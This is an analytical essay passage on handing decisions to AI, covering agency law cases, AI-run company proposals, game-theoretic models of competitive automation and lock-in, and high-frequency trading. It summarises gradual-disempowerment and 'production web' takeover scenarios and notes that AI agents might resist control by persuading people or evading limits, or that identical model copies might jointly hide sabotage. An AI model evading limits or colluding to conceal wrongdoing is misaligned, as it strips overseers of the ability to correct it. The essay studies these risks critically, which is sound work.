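In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman treats modern states and companies as artificial agents that people built centuries before AI. They outlive their members, carry debts across generations and make decisions that no individual would make. Thomas Hobbes had called the state an artificial man in 1651. Runciman thinks the effects of AI will depend heavily on how states and companies use it, because they already have the money, the armies and the legal rights.

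Harari is more worried that companies will give AI systems a way to acquire such things. According to AI Directory's summary, his June 2026 column in the *Financial Times* compares companies run by AI with the Dutch East India Company, which governed parts of what is now Indonesia for its own benefit. He warns that AI-run companies could become "AI states" that are even harder to control.

The history of the Dutch East India Company shows that a power isn't necessarily safe just because people can withdraw it. The Dutch parliament chartered the company in 1602 and allowed it to make treaties, build forts and raise soldiers in Asia. In 1621 its forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade. The Dutch state finally took the company over in the 1790s, when it was close to bankruptcy. The people who granted and withdrew its power lived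 in the Netherlands, and the Bandanese had no say in either decision. The comparison is weaker as evidence about AI, because human directors, governors and soldiers ran the company throughout, so its history can't show whether software could run one.

### When a delegate binds the person who sent it

Long before software existed, the law had to settle when one person's decision counts as another's. Suppose a bank tells a loan officer that she may approve loans of up to 50,000. She has actual authority, because the bank has led her to believe that it wants her to approve such loans. The bank then privately cuts her limit to 20,000 but lets her keep her title and office. A customer who reasonably believes she can still approve a loan of 40,000 can usually hold the bank to it. She has apparent authority, which depends on what the bank has led the customer to believe.

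A program can't have either kind of authority under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute. According to its commentary, a computer program can't legally be an agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it. An agent must agree to act for someone else and owes that person loyalty, but a program can't agree to anything or owe anyone loyalty. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, its user is as responsible as they would be for any other faulty tool.

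Although this is the instrument view in legal form, it often favours the people the software affects. A company can sometimes escape a bargain by showing that its employee exceeded her authority and that the customer should have known, but it is harder to make that argument about a tool.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused when he asked for the money. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called a remarkable submission. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about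 C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but the case shows how the actor view could help a company avoid responsibility.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a US case about job applications, concerns a different delegate, the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, and he began to think no person was reading his applications, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. He sued in 2023. He claims that Workday's screening tools put older, Black and disabled applicants at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended this.

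American laws against discrimination in hiring cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley pursue the claim that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated applicant screening to it. The alleged agent is the company, and nobody in the case argues that the program itself is one.

In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the lawsuit, including claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports. She dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds. Workday had objected that California law shouldn't protect people who applied for jobs in other states. According to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, this objection failed because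 the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed, trained and ran its tools in California, and that the rejections therefore came from there.

None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate or who made the decisions. Workday says its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers "maintain full control" of hiring, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The email at 1:30 is good evidence that nobody read Mobley's application that night. But if the employer had set the software to reject anyone without a particular qualification, the decision was mostly the employer's. If Workday's model had ranked him low for reasons the employer never saw, Workday played a much larger part in it. The two sides will need evidence about how each employer had set up the software.

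Wartenberg's idea of alignment helps explain why the case matters to applicants even if Workday is right that each customer controls its own hiring. Such an employer can stop using a tool whenever it likes, but an applicant who meets the same tool at 100 employers can't escape it by applying elsewhere.

### Can an AI system be a legal person?

Argentina has come closest to creating companies that AI could run. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a reform of company law that includes "automated companies", which could operate without employees. Milei promoted them in the *Financial Times* as "non-human corporations". According to AI Directory's summary, he wrote that human shareholders could take part but didn't have to.

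The bill was less radical than this description, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, in which lawyers say that such a company would need a human administrator to oversee it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, adds that it would need a human founder with unlimited liability. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the original text as allowing boards made up of AI agents. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but in each of them the legal person would be the company, and a program such as ChatGPT would gain no rights or property.

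Article 14 of the bill makes the company pay for damage caused by its AI systems out of its own assets, as Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros* explains. If a company with assets of 1 million does 5 million of damage, its victims can't recover more than a fifth of their losses unless somebody else is liable too. Harari also objected that prison deters human executives but not AI systems. Existing companies can't go to prison either, but their managers can, and this is a large part of what keeps a company within the law.

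On 19 August, iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the government had backed down and would require automated companies to name a responsible person. The minister behind the reform, Federico Sturzenegger, said there was a consensus in Congress that the companies would operate autonomously under human supervision, according to La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo* (2026). The bill was still before the Senate after the announcement, iProfesional reports. Human supervision could mean little in practice, since a person named as responsible for a thousand automated decisions a day is in the same position as the loan reviewer who signs files without reading them.

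The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, but these laws may not stop a program from running a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could found a limited liability company, bind it by contract to do whatever a program decides, and then leave it without any human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. If courts did, the program would control property and contracts through the company's legal rights, without being a legal person itself.

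Albania went furthest in appearing to give an AI system political office. In September 2025 its parliament approved a cabinet that included Diella, a government website's chatbot, which Prime Minister Edi Rama had named minister for artificial intelligence. Diella was supposed to help award public contracts, where corruption is a persistent problem. Its recorded speech to parliament, delivered by an avatar, included a promise that decisions would be free of favouritism.

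A year later Diella still had no ministry, staff or budget, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. The government had never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition took this question to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors were investigating managers of AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, for allegedly rigging tenders in return for bribes. The prosecutors have found no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme.

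In Searle's terms, Diella received a title without the rights and duties that normally come with it. There is little evidence that anyone has to act on the avatar's decisions, though Albanians may call it a minister. The allegations against AKSHI weaken the argument that software would be incorruptible, because people who can be bribed could still set it up and change it. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports his promise that people would be able to check the process by hand. Such checks would make both systems look more like tools of the procurement office than like its minister.

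### Whose cooperation does power need?

The table below compares these holders of power with a credit model and an AI agent. The entries for the model and the agent describe ordinary commercial use in 2026, and people still dispute whether either holds power.

| Holder | Who grants the power? | Who can withdraw it? | Can the holder resist? | Does it need people's cooperation to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
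| Ruler | Soldiers, officials and subjects who obey | Many of them together, but hardly anyone alone | Yes, with punishments and rewards | Yes, at almost every step |
| Official | Legal rules and whoever appoints her | Whoever can dismiss her or change the rules | To some extent, through expertise, delay and job protection | Yes, from staff and from those who enforce her decisions |
| Company | Company law, investors, staff and customers | Lawmakers, courts and owners; staff and customers can leave | Yes, through lawyers, lobbying or moving abroad | Yes, though less as it automates |
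| Credit model | The lender that acts on its estimates | That lender; for a widely used score, many lenders | No | Very little for each decision, but people build and maintain it |
| AI agent | The organisation that gives it tasks, tools and permissions | That organisation, and often the developer | To some extent, by persuading people or evading limits | Little for digital tasks; yes for hardware, electricity and most physical work |

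AI differs most from the older cases in the last column. A ruler's order passes through people who can see what he wants and may refuse. On the night of 9 November 1989, crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall after a confused announcement about travel. Harald Jäger, an officer at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, couldn't get clear instructions from his superiors and opened the gate without their permission. East Germany's leaders had relied on officers like him to keep that border closed for 28 years.

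Many companies have done serious harm with their employees' cooperation, and the soldiers on the Banda Islands did what their company wanted. But an organisation that relies on people has to pay them, keep them reasonably loyal and avoid orders that too many of them would refuse or report. A lender with a thousand loan officers would struggle to hide a rule against lending to one ethnic group. If its software applied the rule, only a few engineers might know.

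AI systems also need people to supply the electricity, replace broken hardware and renew the contract with the data centre. But unlike a border officer such as Jäger, who knows which order he is refusing, a technician who keeps a data centre running supports every decision made there and usually knows nothing about any of them. She can't refuse to take part in one unfair loan decision without shutting down everything else on the same machines.

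The critics who find the idea of a trust handoff vague, because employees could also wreck their company, have a similar objection here. If all the workers in a country acted together, they could seize shareholders' property, but it would be strange to conclude that the shareholders have lost power over their companies. On this view, it shouldn't matter much that a company's AI agents could wreck it too.

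The critics are right that being able to do harm together isn't the same as being in charge. But the subjects La Boétie described could also have brought down their tyrant by acting together. The difficulty of acting together protects a tyrant from his subjects and shareholders from their employees, but AI agents may not have this difficulty.

Suppose secretly wrecking a company takes 50 insiders, each with a 5% chance of reporting the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Now suppose 50 copies of one model replace them, each with the same 5% chance, but the copies always make the same choice. The chance that nobody reports the plan rises to 95%. Real copies have different tasks and information, so they won't always agree. Even so, 50 copies of a model provide much less protection than 50 people who are each as likely to report wrongdoing.

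The employees also have reasons to keep the company alive. They want their wages, they don't want to go to prison, and most would find sabotage shameful. An agent has no wages to lose, so its owner has to rely on its training and on restricting what it can do. If the training went well, the similarity between copies is an advantage because all fifty will be honest, but any hidden flaw will also be present in all fifty. A company can reduce this risk by using models from several developers and having some check the work of others, much as a bank has one employee request a payment and another approve it. This works only to the extent that the models fail in different ways, and models trained on similar data may well share some faults.

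## Why does competition push decisions to machines?

Having one AI model check another costs money, and having people check it usually costs more. A company that keeps these checks has to compete with rivals that may have dropped them. The company may hand over decisions it would prefer to keep, but how far this happens depends on what the rivals gain by moving first.

### Cost, speed, scale and fear

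The simplest pressure to automate is the cost of each decision. If a loan officer earns 30 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a file, each review costs 10. A bank can afford that for a mortgage, but not for a small loan on which it expects to earn 8. The bank would have this reason to automate even without competitors.

A company's speed matters mostly relative to that of its competitors. If borrowers tend to accept the first offer they get, a lender that answers within a minute will take customers from one that answers the next day. If every lender took a day, none would lose customers for being slow.

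Software also handles sudden growth more easily than people do. When applications double, a lender that relies on people has to hire and train more staff, while one that relies on software mainly needs more computing power. Software also makes it practical to make decisions that would hardly exist otherwise, such as regularly reconsidering the credit limits of millions of cardholders.

Finally, companies may automate because they expect their rivals to, before anyone knows whether it pays. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026, *The AI Layoff Trap*). Executives who believe him have a reason to automate quickly even if he is wrong. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such races a "risk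 amplifier" because they push companies to deploy systems before testing them adequately.

### A game with two lenders

Suppose two lenders, A and B, each choose between reviewing every case by hand and automating without review. Each lender's yearly profit depends on both choices.

| | B reviews | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 10 each | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
| A automates | A earns 14, B earns 5 | 8 each |

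If B reviews, A earns 14 by automating and 10 by reviewing. If B automates, A earns 8 by automating and 5 by reviewing. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both automate and earn 8, although each would earn 10 if both kept their reviewers.

The numbers make sense if a lender that automates alone wins customers by being faster and cheaper. When both lenders automate, neither takes customers from the other, and both make bad loans that human reviewers would have caught. This is a dilemma only if those losses exceed what the lenders save on salaries.

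Now suppose a regulator charges 5 to any lender that automates without review. A lender that automates while the other reviews earns 14 − 5 = 9, less than the 10 it would earn by reviewing too. If both automate, each earns 8 − 5 = 3, less than the 5 a lender earns by reviewing while the other automates. Both lenders therefore review and earn 10 each, and neither pays the charge.

A smaller charge may not work. With a charge of 2, both lenders still automate and earn 6 each. With a charge of 3.5, a lender earns 10.5 by automating alone but only 4.5 if both automate, so one automates and the other reviews. Both review only if the charge exceeds 4.

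The original dilemma assumes that the lenders choose only once and can't make a binding agreement. If they face the same choice every year, each can threaten to automate permanently as soon as the other does. A lender that automates first then gains 4 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so one that plans more than a few years ahead does better to keep reviewing. This restraint is easier to maintain between two lenders that can observe each other than among two hundred that can't. An explicit agreement to keep decisions slow might also violate competition law.

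Whether automation leaves both lenders worse off matters even more. If the software is good enough for each to earn 12 when both automate, they still both automate, but there is no dilemma because they prefer that result. The charge of 5 would then do harm, since the most they could both earn would be 10 each.

The table also leaves out the applicants. They may gain from faster and cheaper loans even if the lenders earn less. They may also lose from wrongful refusals that nobody corrects, even if both lenders earn more. So a dilemma for lenders may not be bad for the public, and automation may still do harm when lenders face no dilemma.

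Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find a similar dilemma in layoffs. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then has less to spend, and every firm in the industry shares the lost sales. Suppose ten firms can each save 30 by automating one job, and each lost job reduces the industry's sales by 40. A firm that automates bears only 4 of that loss, so it gains 26. But if all ten automate, each saves 30 and loses 40 in sales.

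A firm with no competitors would bear the full 40 and keep the worker, so in this model more competition makes the problem worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the loss that falls on other firms, which is 36 in the example. They also find that the problem reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, because those workers then spend more and firms automate too little. They think this is less likely, because workers who lost their jobs in past waves of automation suffered large and lasting losses. But they too assume that firms choose only once, so their model may overstate how hard restraint is.

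The same pattern can appear among individual users. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that each person may sensibly save time by not checking an AI system's output, but together they lower the standards of knowledge they all rely on. Hila thinks better communication and institutional rules could prevent this by committing people to check.

AI companies describe their own situation similarly. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. It thinks pausing alone would achieve much less and would mainly change which company is in front. This argument clearly suits a company that wants to continue, but verification really is difficult, because training a model is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

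### When people become the slowest step

Competition can also turn against the human checks that remain. Suppose a process takes 100 hours, of which people work 20 and machines 80. If the machines become ten times faster, their part takes 8 hours and the whole process takes 28. The total speed-up is

1/(0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1/(0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6.

People now take up 20 of the 28 hours, or about 71% of the time, although they work as before. This follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to explain the limit on how much adding processors can speed up a computation. Even infinitely fast machines couldn't make this process more than five times faster.

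A manager who wants to save more time will therefore look for ways to reduce the human time. Doubling the machines' speed again would save 4 hours, while halving the human time would save 10. A competitor that removed the human work would finish in 8 hours.

In software development, human work already limits how much time AI can save. *Academia x Industry* (2026) draws on a 2019 study of 5,928 software developers at Microsoft, who spent about 44% of their time on tasks AI can now assist, such as coding, testing and documentation. Making all of those tasks ten times faster would make the developers only 1.66 times faster overall. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), one practitioner says code generation has become 10 to 25 times faster, while the capacity to review code has not kept up. Others find AI-written code harder to review because there is no author to ask what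 it was meant to do. These accounts are opinions rather than measurements, but Anthropic has also found that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

Anthropic responded by having Claude read every proposed change before it goes into the company's software. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The company's existing process had let all of those bugs through.

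In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring human review. He thinks agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply, and that people who have to review everything agents write can't keep up or provide meaningful assurance. He has a point about reviewers who sign what they haven't read, but a signature also identifies someone who will answer for the result. *From Horizontal Layering to Vertical Integration* (2026) describes a software project that required a person to sign off on every line of AI-generated code because an AI system can't assume liability.

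The arithmetic also overstates the pressure in many workplaces, because it assumes that each step waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to chip design, notes that people can review one piece of work while machines produce the next. A mortgage lender that drops a 20-minute credit review saves almost no time if the applicant still has to wait three weeks for a house valuation. Reviewers' work may also be worth the 71% of the time it takes.

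Some human work may be hard to remove. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which an agent can't make correctly without learning what the person wants. If one decision in ten is like this, a task with 1,000 decisions needs 100 human judgements, and one with 10,000 needs 1,000. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the task unless the effort per decision falls to zero. Liang acknowledges that this result follows largely from the assumptions, and that an agent able to learn during the task could avoid this limit.

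According to Liang, people become dispensable first in routine work whose results a machine can check. Lending only partly fits this description. Most applications are routine, but it can take years to find out whether a borrower will repay, and a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### From market pressure to entanglement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, apply this reasoning to whole economies. They call the process "erosion of control" and describe it in stages.

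Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors that do. Companies that try to keep human oversight find that business now moves faster than people can follow, so replacing human managers comes to seem inevitable.

Dependence on AI then reinforces itself, because once AI systems set the pace, other companies need more AI to keep up. At first the systems write emails and handle administrative work, but later they run departments and supply chains too complex for any person to manage.

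Eventually markets and essential infrastructure come to depend on AI. By then people have lost the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would destroy their livelihoods, just as shutting down the power grid would. Armies face the same pressure, because one without AI would lose to one with it. People hand over control through small decisions, each justified by the time or money it saves, so no AI system has to seize it. The gradual disempowerment thesis, that humans could lose influence over society step by step, rests on similar reasoning.

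One stage doesn't automatically lead to the next. Market pressure requires a large advantage from automating, and self-reinforcing dependence requires that one company's automation increases other companies' need to automate. The second condition is plausible for a company negotiating with suppliers whose software replies within seconds. It is much less plausible for a care home, because automation at another home doesn't make its own residents need faster decisions. Entanglement is harder to undo when switching costs are high, and these differ greatly between systems.

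The comparison with the power grid also supports less than Hendrycks and colleagues take from it. Nobody can shut down a national grid without enormous harm, but engineers still control it, and governments decide who runs it and at what price. A society could become just as dependent on AI while people still directed what it does. The conclusion that control passes to the AI systems also requires evidence that people could no longer foresee or correct the systems' decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to expect this when they describe the systems' speed and complexity, but they assert it more than they demonstrate it.

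The AI researcher Andrew Critch told an earlier version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies start selling software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other in materials, construction and utilities, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside it. Their human staff retire on generous terms.

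Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to show in court that the companies harm anybody. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

In Critch's second version of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules either relax them or lose business to countries without them. All the versions end the same way, which Critch compares to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. He concludes that stopping or fixing one AI system or company may achieve little, and that people may have to reduce the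 competitive pressure.

This is a good argument for looking beyond individual systems, but the stories' shared ending isn't independent evidence, because Critch wrote all three so that competition never lets up. The least supported step is the one where the companies stop needing people. Until then, they have to sell to human customers, and governments can tax them, break them up or cut off their electricity. Companies that trade with each other still depend on courts to enforce their contracts. Critch may be right that such controls would weaken as the companies grew richer, but his stories don't show how likely this is.

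### A race people can't join

High-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells securities within tiny fractions of a second, is the best-documented case of competition pushing people out of a decision. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) describes a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, completed in 2010 at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. By 2013 the cable was obsolete because microwave links took only 8.5 milliseconds.

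Traders wanted this speed to profit from small gaps between prices. A future that follows the S&P 500 index trades in Chicago, and a fund that follows the same index trades in New York. When the future's price jumps, the fund's price takes a moment to catch up, and whoever buys the fund first makes a profit. Budish and colleagues found about a thousand such opportunities a day for this one pair, worth around $75 million a year.

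Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of a trading opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. A blink takes about 400 milliseconds, so people were too slow even at the start. Investment in speed made the opportunities harder to catch, but the median profit per unit traded hardly changed, so the reward for being fastest remained.

Budish and colleagues describe the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Firms that offer to buy and sell at posted prices also have to invest in speed, because otherwise faster traders will accept their outdated offers before they can withdraw them. The firms recover the cost by charging investors more to trade. All the firms would be better off if none invested in speed, but each one gains by investing.

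*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured the race directly, using records that included failed attempts to trade. Earlier data recorded only successful trades, so it didn't show which firms had lost a race. According to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the records contained 2.2 billion messages between firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. The study found about one race a minute for each of the largest companies' shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume.

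The average race was worth very little, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They calculate that ending the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade promptly, by 17%. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

These costs come from racing, which is a narrower problem than automation. Budish and colleagues claim that trading costs are higher than necessary, not that they are higher than before electronic trading. Under their remedy, computers would still trade, but exchanges would collect orders and process them together at fixed intervals, so that orders arriving in the same interval would compete on price. If the interval is one second, being a millisecond faster is worth only a thousandth as much as before. In the published version, Budish, Cramton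 and Shim (2015) give a tenth of a second as an example. Both intervals would weaken the reason to race but would still be too short for a person to make the decisions.

People still design the trading programs, set limits on their losses and can switch them off, but they no longer decide individual trades. If a firm gave those decisions back to people, its competitors would beat it to every trade. Few other decisions depend so much on being first. A borrower may prefer a quick answer, but the second-fastest lender still gets plenty of customers.

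### Do automated lenders win?

Andreas Fuster, Matthew Plosser, Philipp Schnabl and James Vickery found in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019) that US mortgage lenders with online and largely automated applications increased their market share from 2% in 2010 to 8% in 2016. These lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others and coped better when demand surged, and their borrowers didn't default more often.

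This fits the idea that faster lenders take customers from slower ones, but technology wasn't the only reason the faster ones grew. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru attributed about 60% of the growth of non-bank mortgage lenders, including online ones, to the heavier regulation of banks and about 30% to technology. Many of the online lenders still employed people to assess applications, so their success is better evidence for automating the process than for removing human judgement.

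*Rise of the Machines*, by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, reports an experiment in which car loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those approved by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. In *Machine + Man*, however, human adjustments improved the loan portfolios. Whether automation pays therefore depends on the lender and its software.

Where the software does better, two competing lenders are more like the pair that earn 12 each by automating than the pair that earn 8. They would want to automate even without a rival, so a growing market share is weak evidence that competition has trapped anyone. Stronger evidence would be lenders dropping reviews they knew were worth the cost, but none of these studies looked for that.

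### Why most companies move more slowly

In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose quickly, from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). But more than three-quarters of firms still don't use it, which suggests that competition isn't yet forcing every company to automate. The figure also doesn't separate firms that let AI make decisions from those that use it to draft emails.

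McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit. This could mean that AI isn't much use yet. It could also mean that firms' advantages are cancelling out, as in the two-lender game, where profits don't rise if both lenders automate. To tell which, we would need to know whether customers were getting lower prices or better service.

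Some companies have given work back to people. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company started hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot and decided to cut 45 call-centre jobs, then reversed the cuts and admitted that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary. Both cases concern customer service rather than credit decisions, and Klarna kept its assistant. But they show that automating too much can also hurt a company's ability to compete, since dissatisfied customers can leave.

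The law can also encourage human review. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed. Such rules work like the charge in the two-lender game only if companies expect to pay. If a regulator catches one in ten lenders that automate without review, the fine must exceed 40 for its expected cost to be more than 4.

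A lender can also avoid the charge cheaply by paying someone to sign decisions without reading them. Effective oversight costs more, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Bastani and Cachon, who found that motivating people to provide it becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Liability will therefore probably keep reviewers employed even after they stop reviewing decisions properly.

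How fast decisions move to machines seems to depend mostly on how much a company gains by being first. In trading, where the first to act takes the whole gain, people were already too slow in 2005. Online mortgage lenders took six years to gain six percentage points of the market. If AI use among US firms keeps growing by 4 points every eight months, it will reach half of them in about 2031, while more than half of large companies would be using agents in 2027. These straight-line projections are crude, and both dates could come sooner if agents become cheaper or more capable. Even so, while a rule to keep people in high-frequency trading would already have been too late two decades ago, regulators probably have several years to decide which loan refusals need a real review.

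## How does dependence make a delegated decision hard to take back?

A regulator that waits several years before requiring real reviews may find that few lenders can still carry them out. By then the experienced reviewers may have left, and the lenders' contracts and computer systems may be designed around software making the decisions. The lenders would still have the right to take the decision back, but they would be institutionally dependent on the system, meaning they could no longer do their work at acceptable cost without it. Dependence can keep a decision delegated even after the competitive pressure that led an organisation to delegate it has eased, or after the software has proved disappointing.

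### How the worse option can win

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a market can settle on one technology even if another would have served its users better. His model applies to technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. EH.net's encyclopedia entry *path dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits from using the same gauge as the lines it connects to. Engineers also improve a technology as they learn from its use.

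Human review and automation can both have increasing returns. If many institutions employ reviewers, each can hire trained people more easily. If many institutions automate, vendors find and fix more faults, and new staff already know the product.

Suppose that human review is worth 8 + 0.5n to an institution and automation is worth 5 + 0.5n, where n is the number of other institutions already using that option. If equal numbers use each, review is worth 3 more. Now suppose that eight institutions have automated, perhaps because a vendor offered them a free trial, and none use review. Automation is then worth 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 to the next institution and review is worth 8, so it automates. If the eight had chosen review instead, review would have been worth 12 to the next institution.

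| Lead of automation over review | Automation is worth | Review is worth | Next institution chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | Review |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | Automation |
| 20 | 15 | 8 | Automation |

The table assumes that nobody uses review yet, but the choice depends only on automation's lead. Automation wins when that lead is more than six, because half the lead is then more than 3. Each new user adds another 0.5 to its advantage. When the lead is eight, a government could persuade the next institution to use review by paying it 2. When the lead is 20, it would have to pay more than 7. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur also concluded that small subsidies have no effect once a technology is far enough ahead, while large ones can drive the leader out altogether.

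In Arthur's model, each adopter chooses once and keeps its choice. An institution that can change its choice also has to consider the switching cost, which is the cost of leaving one system for another or for human work. Suppose that an automated institution has to spend 3 on hiring and training before it can return to review. Returning is then worth 8 + 0.5n − 3 = 5 + 0.5n, which is the same formula as for automation. The switching cost cancels review's whole advantage, so the institution stays automated if automation leads by even one institution.

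Arthur was especially interested in how the early lead arises. Suppose that half of all institutions have complicated cases and value the two options as above, while the other half have simple cases and value automation at 8 + 0.5n and review at 5 + 0.5n. They choose one after another in random order, and follow their own preference in a tie. At first each institution picks the option it prefers, so the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability. Once either option is seven ahead, both kinds of institution always choose it.

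The guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk that stops at either of two barriers. From an even start, automation has a 50% chance of reaching its barrier first. If it happens to be three ahead, its chance is (7 + 3)/14, or 71%. The chance is higher because a few institutions with simple cases happened to choose early, not because automation has become more suitable.

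The model's result depends on returns that keep growing as more users join. If other users stop adding value once there are four, automation is never worth more than 7 to an institution with complicated cases, so it will always prefer review, which is worth at least 8. Arthur accepted that two technologies can share a market under conditions like these.

His best-known example is also disputed. He thought typists were stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although a rival layout, the Dvorak, was reportedly 35% faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence for Dvorak was poor, and that a US government test in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining typists. Their point is a good one and applies beyond keyboards, since a bank may keep the same software for twenty years because it likes the software or because it is locked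 in.

### An equation for delegating to AI

Hila adapts Arthur's approach to people who can either check an AI system's work or simply accept it. The value of delegating when n people do so is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn.

P(n) is the quality of the results and C is the effort it takes to get them. The last term comes from Arthur, where r is what each person gains from every additional person who works the same way. In Hila's model, unlike Arthur's, quality falls as n rises, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge the results.

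Suppose that quality is 60 when ten people delegate and drops by 1 with each further person. Let C be 10 and r be 0.5. With ten people, delegating is worth 60/10 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 to each of them. With thirty, it is worth 40/10 + 0.5 × 30 = 19. Quality has fallen by a third, but each person has more reason to delegate. Each new user makes delegating worth more as long as r is larger than the quality lost per new user divided by C, which here is 1/10 = 0.1.

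Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in". Careful users start accepting AI output unchecked because most others do, and anyone who still checks everything can't keep up. The institutional rules that Hila recommends may prevent this, and so may a stubborn minority who keep checking. Delegation lock-in can also break down by itself if errors multiply and nobody can tell good work from bad.

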